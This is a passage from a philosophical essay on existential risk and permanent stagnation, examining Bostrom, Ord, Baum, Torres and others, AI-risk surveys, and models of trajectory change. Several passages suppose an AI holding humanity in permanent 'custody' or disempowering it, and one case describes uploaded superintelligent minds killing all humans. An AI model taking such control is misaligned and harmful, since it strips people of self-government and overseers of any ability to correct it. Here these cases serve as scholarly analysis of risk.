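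They distinguish four kinds of trajectory.

- On a *status quo* trajectory, civilization persists into the distant future in a state broadly similar to its current one.
- On a *catastrophe* trajectory, one or more events do it significant harm.
- On a *technological transformation* trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course.
- On an *astronomical* trajectory, it expands beyond its home planet into the accessible parts of the cosmos.

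The classes can overlap. A technological breakthrough might lead to a catastrophe, for instance, or to expansion into space.

Much of what Bostrom calls plateauing would be a status quo trajectory in Baum and colleagues' scheme. A civilization that stays slightly richer than today's for as long as the Earth is habitable has suffered an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2013 definition. Baum and colleagues would count it as staying roughly level, because they use "catastrophe" for a different kind of trajectory.

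Baum and colleagues point out that staying level could mean that the state of civilization stays the same, that existing trends continue, or that trends keep changing in the way they change now. These meanings can conflict. If an economy grows steadily for several centuries, the trend has continued, but the society at the end may look nothing like the one at the start. Baum and colleagues define a status quo trajectory as one that involves no radical change in the state of civilization or its underlying trends, and that keeps civilization's important attributes recognizable to people today. This definition still allows considerable change. They cite United Nations projections that put the world population in 2100 between about 9.5 and 13.5 billion, with 95% probability, and regard the different population paths they plot as all within the status quo.

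A plateau therefore differs somewhat from a status quo trajectory. Suppose medicine extends the average life to 300 years and machines do nearly all the work, but progress then stops permanently, still far below what is feasible. Bostrom would call this a plateau because he compares a civilization with the best that technology allows. Baum and colleagues compare it with the present, so they would more naturally call it a technological transformation.

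### What their scheme leaves to ethics

Baum and colleagues set out several ethical theories and note which features of the future matter under each, without claiming that a status quo trajectory would be good. Some theories add up everyone's quality of life, so the number of people matters a great deal. Others use the average, or the quality of life of the worst-off. Under another kind of theory, humanity's survival and flourishing into the future have value, but the size of the population at any one time does not.

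A person who accepts the adding-up theory and values future welfare as much as present welfare will think a permanent status quo enormously worse than a happy expansion into space. Baum and colleagues use this theory as an illustration, though they stress that some of them disagree with it. They derive five candidate priorities from it: preventing extinction, preventing the permanent loss of advanced civilization, hastening beneficial technology, hastening beneficial settlement of space, and improving welfare in the near term. Which should come first depends on facts about the future as well as on the theory. Someone who values only that humanity continues and flourishes might be satisfied with the status quo for as long as it lasted.

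Someone committed to judging futures by adding up the value in them can reach much the same verdict on a plateau as Bostrom does, but has to argue for it. Baum and colleagues' categories don't settle the question by definition, so they can also be used by someone who thinks that ordinary life on Earth, continued for a very long time, would be a fine future. However, their scheme has no special term for what such a future would miss.

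It can also reveal losses unrelated to technology. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and suggest that factory farming may cause so much suffering that the world's total value is currently negative. If so, a status quo that preserved factory farms indefinitely would be terrible even if the people in it were delighted with it. This resembles Ord's example of a world that never recognizes a serious injustice. Baum and colleagues add that the farms need not persist under the status quo, since meat grown without animals might replace them.

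"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" argues that status quo trajectories are unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical processes. An AI that deliberately kept human society from changing would answer Bostrom's 2009 objection to a plateau near the present level by supplying a reason for development to halt so abruptly. It would answer the astronomical objection only if it also moved the people or protected the Earth from the Sun.

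Their definition of "human civilization" is a bigger problem for the custody case. It includes any civilization that traces back to the current human population, even one led by machines that humans built. If the ruling AI spreads across the galaxies, human civilization in this sense has followed an astronomical trajectory, while the humans themselves remain on one planet. Bostrom's broad definition of "humanity" has a similar problem. A definition this broad is convenient for studying very long periods, in which humans may evolve into something else, but it can hide what happens to the people who stay behind.

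### How surveys turn the categories into questions

Philosophers can leave a threshold vague, but survey writers need a question that thousands of strangers can answer in a minute or two. Small choices of wording determine which futures the answers cover.

AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers one such question in several rounds of its survey. In 2023 it asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, quotes the question in full.

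The newest survey results appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (about 10%). After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

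The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined 1,489 people's answers to three versions of the question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

These answers have obvious weaknesses as forecasts. Nine in ten of those invited did not reply. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they appeared. The respondents had no record of similar events from which to calculate a probability.

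*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The 1,321 who answered the general question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Depending on how the question was framed, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The median therefore doubled from 5% to 10% in fourteen months, while the mean rose by about two percentage points. The doubling makes the change look larger than it is, because people asked for a small probability often choose a round number, and 10 is the next obvious one after 5. AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical from 2016 to 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so comparing its rounds with one another is much safer than comparing them with other surveys.

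### Which surviving futures the AI Impacts question includes

Because it includes "disempowerment", the question covers more than extinction. Full AI custody very probably counts as disempowerment, because the humans cannot repeal the AI's rules or remove the AI, and the arrangement never ends. However, a respondent might be unsure how to read "similarly". If it means that the loss of control must be as complete and lasting as extinction, custody qualifies. If it means that the outcome must be about as bad as extinction, a respondent who thinks a billion healthy people are doing rather well might leave custody out. The milder variant, in which people may develop freely within the solar system, is even less certain to qualify.

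Some plateaus clearly fall outside the question. If humanity votes to give up technological progress, it has used its power, even if unwisely, and AI may have had nothing to do with it. A plateau also falls outside the question if progress stops because the remaining problems are too hard. Bostrom would count both cases as permanent stagnation, but a researcher who was certain of either one could answer 0% without contradiction.

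Conversely, people might lose control to machines in a world that still reaches technological maturity. That could be disempowerment without stagnation, at least if the machines are part of "humanity" in Bostrom's broad sense.

Human tyranny is harder to classify. If a small group used AI to rule everyone else forever, nearly all humans would lose their power, but the human species, represented by its rulers, would not. This is a serious gap because many respondents worry about a similar outcome. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, roughly 70% thought authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. It is unclear how many respondents had such a tyranny in mind when they answered the question about disempowerment.

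The published figures also combine extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who answers 10% may think that if AI goes wrong, it will probably kill everyone, or that it will probably keep everyone alive in some reduced condition. The survey therefore gives no estimate for custody or any other survivable outcome.

### Why the percentages don't compare

AI Impacts' survey shows how much wording can matter. In the 2024 round, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, and a 50% chance of every occupation being fully automated by 2098. The two questions sound closely related, but the answers are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts cannot fully explain the difference, though the definitions and framing may account for part of it.

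Survey results also depend on who is asked. In the Harvard study, people attending an event about AI risk answered a slightly modified version of the disempowerment question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the researchers' 5% largely to the audience's self-selection, along with changes to the wording and answer format and more than two years of AI progress.

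Other surveys define the bad outcome by the number of deaths. In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters, asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The question includes disasters that humanity would recover from within a century or two, which neither Bostrom nor Ord would call existential. It excludes AI custody if the AI takes control without killing that many people, no matter how long it stays in charge.

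A question that defined permanent collapse as humanity staying below a minimum population or level of output would also exclude custody. Such a question suits Greaves's post-war world of subsistence farmers. But a billion healthy people in custody would be far above any minimum low enough to single out those farmers, and ten billion people on a comfortable plateau would be even further above it. Output and population are easy to measure, but they don't capture what people will never get, which is what makes a plateau a catastrophe, if it is one.

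The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives experts' estimate of a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This outcome is closer to Ord's enforced dystopia and relevant to how one might begin. But the estimate only runs to 2040, so it doesn't distinguish a regime that would fall in 2050 from one that would rule for a million years.

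The 10% figure refers to at least three different things. It is the median in AI Impacts' latest round. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* says that more than 270 experts, in a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, put a 10% chance on AI causing over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years without further safeguards. The same article reports that Nobel laureate and modern AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks it is not unreasonable to put a 10% chance on AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade.

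| Estimate | Outcome | Surviving futures included |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 5% in 2023 (Grace and colleagues) and 10% in 2024 (Portfolio) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Full AI custody, on the natural reading, but not plateaus that humans choose or cannot avoid |
| 10%, more than 270 experts (NDTV) | AI causes over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years | Any future that follows such a disaster, including a full recovery |
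| 10%, Hinton (NDTV) | AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade | None |

Subtracting Hinton's figure for extinction from the researchers' figure for extinction or disempowerment is not a reliable way to estimate the chance of a survivable AI takeover. The two figures are equal, so the result would be zero, and neither Hinton nor the researchers have claimed that the chance is zero.

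## Why would stopping short of technological maturity be a catastrophe?

A civilization that never reaches technological maturity has less power over nature than it could have had. Whether that is a catastrophe is a question about value, and Bostrom's 2013 paper contains three arguments that bear on it. One concerns the resources a mature civilization could use, and another concerns keeping options open. The third, from the philosopher Robert Adams, treats the human future as a shared project. Only the resource argument gives much support for reaching maturity itself. The other two support the more modest conclusion that people should remain free to develop further if they want to.

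### The resource argument

Bostrom thinks mature technology would help in two ways. It would let a civilization settle space and so collect far more matter and energy than the Earth and its surroundings can supply. It would also let the civilization get more value from each unit, for instance by keeping people healthy for much longer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever makes a future good, such as happy lives, knowledge or art, takes matter, energy and time to produce.
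2. A mature civilization could obtain far more of these resources than an immature one, and could produce more value from each unit.
3. So a civilization that never matures can produce only a small part of the value humanity could have produced.
4. Permanently losing most of that value is an existential catastrophe.
5. So never reaching maturity is an existential catastrophe.

The two advantages multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a mature civilization has a thousand times the resources of a stagnant one and gets ten times as much value from each unit. The stagnant civilization then produces one ten-thousandth of the possible value. Even if the mature civilization were no more efficient, the stagnant one would produce only a thousandth.

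The value judgement in Bostrom's classification is in step 3, which assumes that value keeps growing roughly in proportion to resources, so that a thousand flourishing worlds are about a thousand times as good as one. Someone who thinks a single flourishing world already achieves most of what matters will reject that assumption.

### Does the definition assume a techno-utopia?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024, first posted in 2021) object that Bostrom's definition builds in an ideal that most people don't share. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: that exploring posthuman ways of living has value (transhumanism), that the sum of well-being should be as large as possible (total utilitarianism), and that, in some situations at least, people ought to choose whatever is best for the very long run (strong longtermism).

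Cremer and Kemp's best example is a future in which humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this future in the same broad class as extinction in a nuclear war next year, and they think many people would find that classification hard to accept.

Cremer and Kemp also offer some evidence that the approach is unusual. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some of those would be total utilitarians. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 responses, 90% of them from men. That survey covers only people who joined a transhumanist society, and Cremer and Kemp say nobody knows how many other people would agree with its ideas. They worry that a field that speaks for humanity, and increasingly advises governments, relies on the values of very few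 people, though they don't claim that an unpopular view must be false.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that two outcomes may belong to the same class without being equally bad, just as burglary and murder are both crimes. That is true, but the resource argument makes it hard to take much comfort from it. Suppose the mature future would be worth a million units, the peaceful billion years one unit, and extinction nothing. Extinction then loses a million units and the plateau loses 999,999. A defender can make the plateau look much better than extinction only by supposing that the gap between the plateau and maturity is smaller, which weakens the reason for calling the plateau a catastrophe in the first place. (The war would also kill billions of people, of course, and most of us think that dreadful for reasons unconnected with the size of the future.)

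*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, also criticizes Bostrom for classing the annihilation of a single people as a local disaster while treating a humanity that merely stays human as an existential failure. The chapter quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that others now fear from climate change.

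Bostrom's categories measure how much of humanity's whole future is lost, and a genocide can be a far greater wrong than a plateau. That is a fair reply about definitions. But Bostrom also draws conclusions about where altruists should put their effort, and Cremer and Kemp quote his phrase "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" for work that falls short. Critics are entitled to ask whose disasters his categories leave out if those categories guide spending.

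### Torres on potential and survival

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, argues that "potential" has no agreed meaning. A transhumanist may think humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman and ever more productive. An anarcho-primitivist may think people will fulfil theirs only by returning to hunting and gathering, and would presumably welcome what Bostrom calls an unrecovered collapse. Others would measure progress by happiness instead of output, as Bhutan's government has tried to do. Torres sees no fact that could settle the dispute.

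The best reply is that resources and technology are useful for nearly any aim, whether or not people want to become posthuman. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes another definition by Torres that fits this reply quite well, covering events that permanently prevent people from using a large part of the cosmos's resources to create astronomical amounts of "those things that we find valuable". The definition doesn't specify what those things are, but it still assumes that people should want astronomical amounts of them.

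This will satisfy someone who cares about happiness more than output, but not the primitivist, who sees powerful technology itself as the harm. Living by foraging while keeping such technology in reserve isn't the life he has in mind.

Torres also describes a case in which intelligent life reaches technological maturity without humanity. Engineers upload a religious extremist's mind to a computer, where it copies itself many times. The copies make themselves superintelligent, kill every human, spread through the cosmos and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and done everything technology allows, so on Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe has occurred.

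A defender might call the killing an atrocity and insist that "existential catastrophe" is just a technical term for something else. That is consistent, but it implies that the people who murdered humanity could achieve humanity's success on its behalf. Torres tentatively suggests restricting the definition to the current population and any future population that we care about. This deals with the extremists, but it makes the definition depend openly on what people value.

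In *A New Typology of Risks* (2015), Torres argues that "terminal", which normally means fatal, is an odd word for the disasters in Bostrom's classification that people survive. Bostrom also later added "transgenerational" to his scale of scope, so the scale mixes how far a disaster spreads with how long it lasts. It has no proper place for a survivable mutation that a person passes on to every descendant, which affects one individual at first but eventually many generations. Torres would measure spread and duration separately and keep "terminal" for fatal disasters.

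Torres also wanted at first to reserve "existential" for death, but then found reasons to include some disasters that people survive. A repressive world regime that never ended could prevent worthwhile lives as effectively as annihilation would. And people would have no later chance to use what they learned from the disaster. These are good reasons to include a permanent tyranny, but they apply less well to a comfortable plateau, where worthwhile lives continue.

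### Has a happy, modest civilization failed at anything?

Several critics think that a just and contented civilization on a permanent plateau has failed at nothing.

Arepo (2022), a pseudonymous forum author, strongly favours a population ethic that adds up everyone's welfare, but argues in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that the terminology shouldn't assume it. Under the current terminology, Arepo notes, if everybody came to reject that ethic and happily stayed at home, their agreement would itself be an existential catastrophe. An EA Forum post, *Existential risk is badly named*, adds that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction or collapse, but far fewer give reasons to prevent a plateau. It recommends discussing plateaus separately from extinction so that doubts about plateaus don't weaken the case for preventing extinction.

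*Endgame Philosophy* includes the more basic objection that technology is a poor measure of human progress. The Paleolithic paintings at Lascaux still move us, and nobody thinks of them as inferior art because the people who made them had less technology. A society might greatly broaden its experience through art and education without inventing any new machines.

Part of this objection misdescribes Bostrom's view. The chapter presents humanity as stuck on a plateau unless people live much longer, remove most suffering and become much cleverer. In Bostrom's 2009 essay, any one of six such changes is enough, and his 2013 definition requires only that feasible technology be within people's reach.

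A better reply is that some people on the plateau will die young of diseases that better medicine could have cured, however just their society is. A child who dies of leukaemia at six loses perhaps seventy years, and this loss doesn't depend on any theory about people who never exist. A civilization confined to one planet is also more exposed to extinction. Arepo argues that most of such a civilization's loss comes from dying out much sooner than it needed to, rather than from any lower quality of life in the meantime.

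But a civilization could cure childhood cancer and build a defence against asteroids, then stop far short of technological maturity. Showing that it should go on to settle the galaxy still requires the resource argument, which assumes that value keeps rising with resources.

### Does option value require maturity or freedom?

Bostrom's second argument avoids that assumption. We are unsure what the best futures would be like, and some of them may require abilities that nobody has yet. Humanity can pursue such a future once it recognizes it, but only if it can still learn and develop. So humanity has reason to avoid permanent stagnation, whatever turns out to be valuable.

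Two imaginary peoples have roughly our technology and equally pleasant lives. The Decliners could resume research, but every generation debates the question and votes against it. The Forbidden live under a ruler who bans further research and whom nobody can remove. Bostrom would call both peoples permanently stagnant, but only the Forbidden have lost the option of resuming research.

If option value were a reason to reach maturity, it would count equally against both. Instead, it supports having the freedom to choose maturity and the knowledge and means to act on that choice.

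A civilization can also reach technological maturity and lose its options. For example, a world government could have every feasible technology and a creed that nobody may ever revise.

One answer from defenders of technological maturity is that people have an option only if they are able to take it. People who could abolish ageing next year have a choice that people three centuries of research away from it won't have in their lifetimes. This is a good reason to want more technology, though not all technology adds to people's choices. A device that let a government rewrite its subjects' desires, for example, would remove most of their choices.

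Another answer is that the option to develop later can be lost. Skills disappear when nobody practises them, and the Decliners have reason to develop at least far enough to outlive the Earth. But they may have hundreds of millions of years to do so.

For someone who cares only about results, the option's value also depends on how likely the Decliners are to use it. If there is a one in a hundred chance that they will ever change their minds, the option is worth about a hundredth of what they would gain by using it. If their upbringing makes a change of mind practically impossible, it is worth almost nothing, however free the vote. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will think the vote still matters.

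Upbringing is also a problem for Bostrom's 2002 test of whether people can still live the sort of life they aspire to. A prisoner may stop wanting to leave after thirty years, and the ruler of the Forbidden could raise their children to want only the life they have. Such people seem to pass the test, so we also need to ask whether they could have come to want something different and then acted on it.

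Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can keep options open without first deciding what is valuable. They object to Ord's long reflection, which is meant to begin once humanity is safe, arguing that you can't identify the threats to humanity's potential until you know what that potential is, and that nobody wants to preserve the option of a dystopia. People also disagree about the choices along the way, with transhumanists seeing danger in slower technological progress and others seeing it in faster progress.

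People can recognize some threats before they agree about what is valuable. Almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could remove many futures that are plausibly good. An unbreakable ban on nearly all development seems to be a threat of this kind, because people who later discovered that the ban was a mistake could not undo it. A narrow ban, such as one on engineered plagues, removes only an option that most people would be glad to lose.

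### The future as a shared project

Adams's argument comes from *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams 1989), his critical notice of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit had argued that our reasons for acting should become more impersonal. Adams proposed instead that we base our thinking about future people on a commitment to the human future as one vast project, or a network of overlapping ones, that people broadly share. The project includes making society more just and peaceful, pursuing science and philosophy, carrying on artistic and cultural traditions, and hoping that our children will have children of their own. Bostrom cites the passage to show that people who aren't utilitarians also have reason to care about existential risk.

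Applied to stagnation, the argument would be that people have reason to carry on worthwhile projects that they share and have inherited, and so have reason to prevent a permanent halt, which would cut some of these projects short. The argument does not depend on how many people the future might contain.

There is some evidence that ordinary people think along these lines. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people about humanity dying out within a hundred years. About 69% of the Americans and 70% of the Chinese called it a bad outcome. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. But a plateau preserves existing progress, so someone could be horrified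 by the loss of Shakespeare and calculus and not much mind if nobody added to them.

Adams's project is also only loosely connected to technological maturity. People on a technological plateau can still make their society fairer, compose music and bring up children. A ban on research would end the scientific part of the project, a serious loss, but the rest doesn't require the greatest feasible control over nature. A technologically mature civilization of machines without feelings would have given up nearly all of the project. Adams's view also answers the complaint about genocide better than the resource argument does. The project includes particular cultural traditions, so destroying a single people damages it directly.

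The difference between choosing not to do something and being unable to choose also matters here. People who share a project can change it or drop parts of it, so a society that gives up one line of research after long debate is still running its own affairs. If a ruler stops all research, the people can no longer make those decisions about their project.

### What people say when the future is very good

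Cremer and Kemp want surveys of what the wider public hopes for from the far future. The closest experiments are about extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the second and third meant that they found extinction "uniquely bad".

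Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions. The control version gave no further information. One version replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. In a fourth, participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences, and read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In the "utopia" version, they read that, unless everybody died, humanity would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The researchers then repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

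The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Sample | Control | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23 | 44 | 47 | 50 | 77 |
| US public | 19 | 35 | 29 | 39 | 67 |
| Oxford students | 37 | – | – | – | 77 |
| People focused on existential risk | 86 | – | – | – | 95 |

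Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who get no prompt focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes afterward. The zebra and sterility versions support this, because both make the immediate harm to people less vivid. However, the effect of sterility in the American sample narrowly missed statistical significance. The reminder about the long term roughly doubled the proportion in both public samples, and the promise of a very good future raised it much further.

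An earlier study of 183 Americans supports the same conclusion. On average, they expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51).

Most participants came to regard the loss of the future as the greater part of the disaster once they heard that the future would be excellent. This counts against the idea that only committed longtermists could think so. But the answers depend heavily on how the future is described, and we can't tell from these results which description people would accept as realistic.

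These results don't show what people think about stagnation. In every version, participants chose between catastrophes of different sizes, and no version described a humanity that survives in comfort but never advances. The utopia text didn't mention space travel, enhanced bodies or any other technology, so a participant could have pictured a peaceful, happy Earth with roughly today's machines, which Bostrom would call permanent stagnation. To test the maturity criterion, researchers would have to ask participants to compare that world with a far more advanced one and with extinction, and to judge which difference is greater. They would also need to vary whether the people in that world had chosen to stop advancing or someone had forbidden them to continue.

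## Is stagnation a category or a change of trajectory?

Bostrom and Ord sort bad futures into kinds. Other writers measure how much an event raises or lowers the value of the long-run future, and they treat permanent stagnation as a very large change on a scale that includes many smaller ones. The two groups mostly agree that permanent stagnation at a low level would be a disaster. They disagree about whether people who want to improve the far future should concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophes or care as much about smaller lasting changes.

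### Trajectory changes

The term "trajectory change" comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He describes the world's development trajectory as a rough summary of how the future will unfold. He suggests picturing it as a set of graphs over time, showing people's wealth, happiness and technology, and how well things are going overall.

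Beckstead distinguishes three kinds of benefit from doing good. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child's better life is a proximate benefit, one that is fairly quick and predictable. The cure also has ripple effects. The parents have more free time and the child grows up to be a more productive worker, which may help the country's economy develop very slightly faster. Beckstead calls this second kind of benefit speeding up development, because the world moves along the same trajectory a little faster. The third kind is a trajectory change, which alters the trajectory itself.

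Two of his examples illustrate the difference. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so Edison mainly made it available sooner. But the men who drafted the United States Constitution could easily have written a different document, and because theirs is hard to amend, it still shapes what the government does.

Trajectory changes can be any size. Beckstead counts the loss of a much-loved dolphin species as a small one and an existential catastrophe as an extreme one. Permanent stagnation is also a trajectory change on this definition, because technology permanently stops advancing. A ten-year pause in research is not a trajectory change if the world then continues on the same path ten years late.

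Some later writers use "trajectory change" more narrowly. *Past and future trajectory changes*, an EA Forum post, reserves the term for improvements that don't come from preventing an existential catastrophe. On that usage, preventing a low plateau would count as preventing an existential catastrophe, while preventing a slightly disappointing future would count as a trajectory change, even if the same policy did both. Beckstead's wider usage makes it easier to compare plateaus of different heights.

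### Significance, persistence and contingency

The philosopher William MacAskill measures lasting changes by their significance, persistence and contingency in his book *What We Owe the Future*. The technical report *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives the mathematics. Significance is the average value per year that a state of affairs adds. Persistence is how long the state of affairs lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which it would not have existed without the event in question. Multiplying the three gives the value that the event added.

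In the report's worked example, a feature of the world would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. The feature exists in all four periods if the event happens, but only in the second and third if it doesn't. Its persistence is therefore four periods, and its contingency is one half. Its significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and the 8 in the two extra periods. Multiplying the three gives 9, which is also the sum of the 1 and the 8.

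Bostrom's classification doesn't measure contingency. If a world government permanently banned research and humanity then lived on for a billion years, the ban's contingency would depend on what would have happened without it. If nobody else would have imposed such a ban, its contingency is 1. If a rival would have imposed the same ban a century later, its contingency is a hundred years out of a billion, or one ten-millionth. Humanity stagnates permanently in both cases, but in the second case the government's ban made very little difference. An event can therefore lead to one of Bostrom's worst categories and still be a tiny change of trajectory, because the category describes only where humanity ended up.

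### Ord's curve

Bostrom and Baum and colleagues drew graphs of a civilization's technological level or size. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws a graph of value. The height of his curve at any moment, v(t), is the value that humanity is achieving per year at that time, and the curve runs from the present to humanity's end, at time τ. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve:

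V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

This equals the average value per year multiplied by the number of years. A future can be better because it lasts longer or because it has more value at each moment, and the two advantages multiply.

The model applies only if value can be at least roughly measured and added up, and if each bit of value belongs to a particular time. Many ethical theories meet these conditions, including the theory that adds up everyone's well-being and some theories that give less weight to additional people. A theory that equates the value of the future with the average well-being of everyone who will ever live does not, because the value of one century then depends on who lives in the others.

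Ord also warns that the model leaves out any part of morality that isn't about value, such as personal freedom. The Decliners, who keep voting against research, and the Forbidden, whose ruler bans it, would have identical curves if their lives were equally good. Someone who thinks the ban itself wrongs the Forbidden has to account for that outside the model.

Ord considers four simple ways of changing the curve. An *advancement* moves it to the left, so humanity reaches every stage a little earlier. A *speed-up* compresses it horizontally, so humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A *gain* raises it by a fixed amount at every moment. Saving an irreplaceable work of art might do this. An *enhancement* raises it by a fixed percentage. Improving humanity's values just before they are locked in might be an enhancement, since it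 could make everything afterward a little better.

The first two depend heavily on whether humanity's end date moves when progress comes sooner. If the Sun or an asteroid determines the date, it doesn't move. If humanity will eventually destroy itself with some dangerous invention, faster progress may bring both the invention and the end forward.

| Change | Effect on the total value of the future |
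|---|---|
| Advancement, end date fixed | (final value per year − present value per year) × years advanced |
| Advancement, end comes sooner too | − present value per year × years advanced |
| Speed-up by a factor of s, end date fixed | (final − average value per year) × (1 − 1/s) × duration |
| Speed-up by a factor of s, end comes sooner too | − average value per year × (1 − 1/s) × duration |
| Gain | extra value per year × duration |
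| Enhancement by a factor of g | (g − 1) × average value per year × duration |

The formulas for advancements and for the speed-up with a fixed end date are approximations that hold for small changes. If the end also comes sooner, an advancement only removes a stretch of history at the present level. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, concludes that our uncertainty about whether progress also brings the end nearer undermines the general case for faster progress.

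The opposites of these changes are a delay, a slow-down, a loss and a diminution. A permanent plateau is closely related to a delay, which Ord suggests modelling as a flat stretch at the present level, after which the old curve resumes. If the flat stretch continues until humanity ends, the delay has become a permanent plateau. But a permanent plateau does not exactly fit any of the four types, because Ord's chapter deals with small changes and a plateau replaces the whole remaining curve with a flat line.

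A flat value curve doesn't always mean stagnation in Bostrom's sense, which concerns technology. A mature civilization might reach a wonderful condition and stay there for a billion years, with a flat but high curve. The curve could also rise for centuries in a society whose technology had stopped advancing, as its people became kinder and its laws fairer.

### What a permanent plateau costs

Suppose, for illustration only, that humanity currently achieves 1 unit of value per year. With continued progress it would soon reach 1,000 units per year and stay there for a billion years, until some outside event ended it. The total would be about a trillion units.

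| Future | Total value | Share of the first future |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues | about 1,000,000,000,000 | 100% |
| A thousand-year delay, then progress | about 999,999,000,000 | 99.9999% |
| Permanent plateau at 10 units a year | 10,000,000,000 | 1% |
| Permanent plateau at 1 unit a year | 1,000,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Extinction after a century at 1 unit a year | 100 | 0.00000001% |

A thousand-year delay reduces the total value by about one millionth. Humanity would have to wait around a hundred million years to lose a tenth of it. So a plateau does its damage by being permanent, and slow progress does very little. If humanity's end date also moved back by a thousand years, the delay would instead add a thousand units.

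The present plateau would have to last a trillion years to match the first future, but Ord expects the Earth to stay habitable for about one billion.

This conclusion depends on counting a year of happiness in the distant future as equal to one today. Economists often discount later benefits. Ord accepts their reasons for discounting money but rejects discounting value merely because it comes later, since he holds that people matter equally whenever they live. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the first future in the table would be worth about 100,000 units, the permanent plateau 100, and the thousand-year delay about 105. The delay would then be almost as bad as the permanent plateau, because discounting would remove nearly all the value of what came after it.

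Delays are also a practical concern. Beckstead points out that some resources may be essential for reaching a higher level of technology but much less necessary afterward. A civilization that advances too slowly might use them up before getting there. The delay would then have become a plateau, possibly without anyone noticing when it happened.

The plateau is still ten million times better than extinction after a century, so a person who can save a doomed humanity only by bringing about a plateau should be very glad to do it. But on these numbers, shifting a tenth of a percentage point of probability from extinction to the first future would be worth just as much.

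### Maxipok

Because an existential catastrophe would destroy so much, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called "maxipok", which means maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is for people trying to do good impartially, and it doesn't require anyone to neglect their children or break their promises. Following it means trying to prevent permanent stagnation as well as extinction.

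Beckstead accepts much of the reasoning behind maxipok. He estimates that lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years of civilization, assuming a surviving civilization can expect to last ten billion years. By comparison, humanity could realistically speed up its technological and moral progress by a few decades at best. But he thinks the rule doesn't follow, because a lasting change in values or social norms might make the whole future a hundredth or a millionth better without preventing any catastrophe. Such a change would do less good than preventing a catastrophe, but it might be much easier to make. He therefore recommends the more general aim of producing good trajectory changes and avoiding bad ones.

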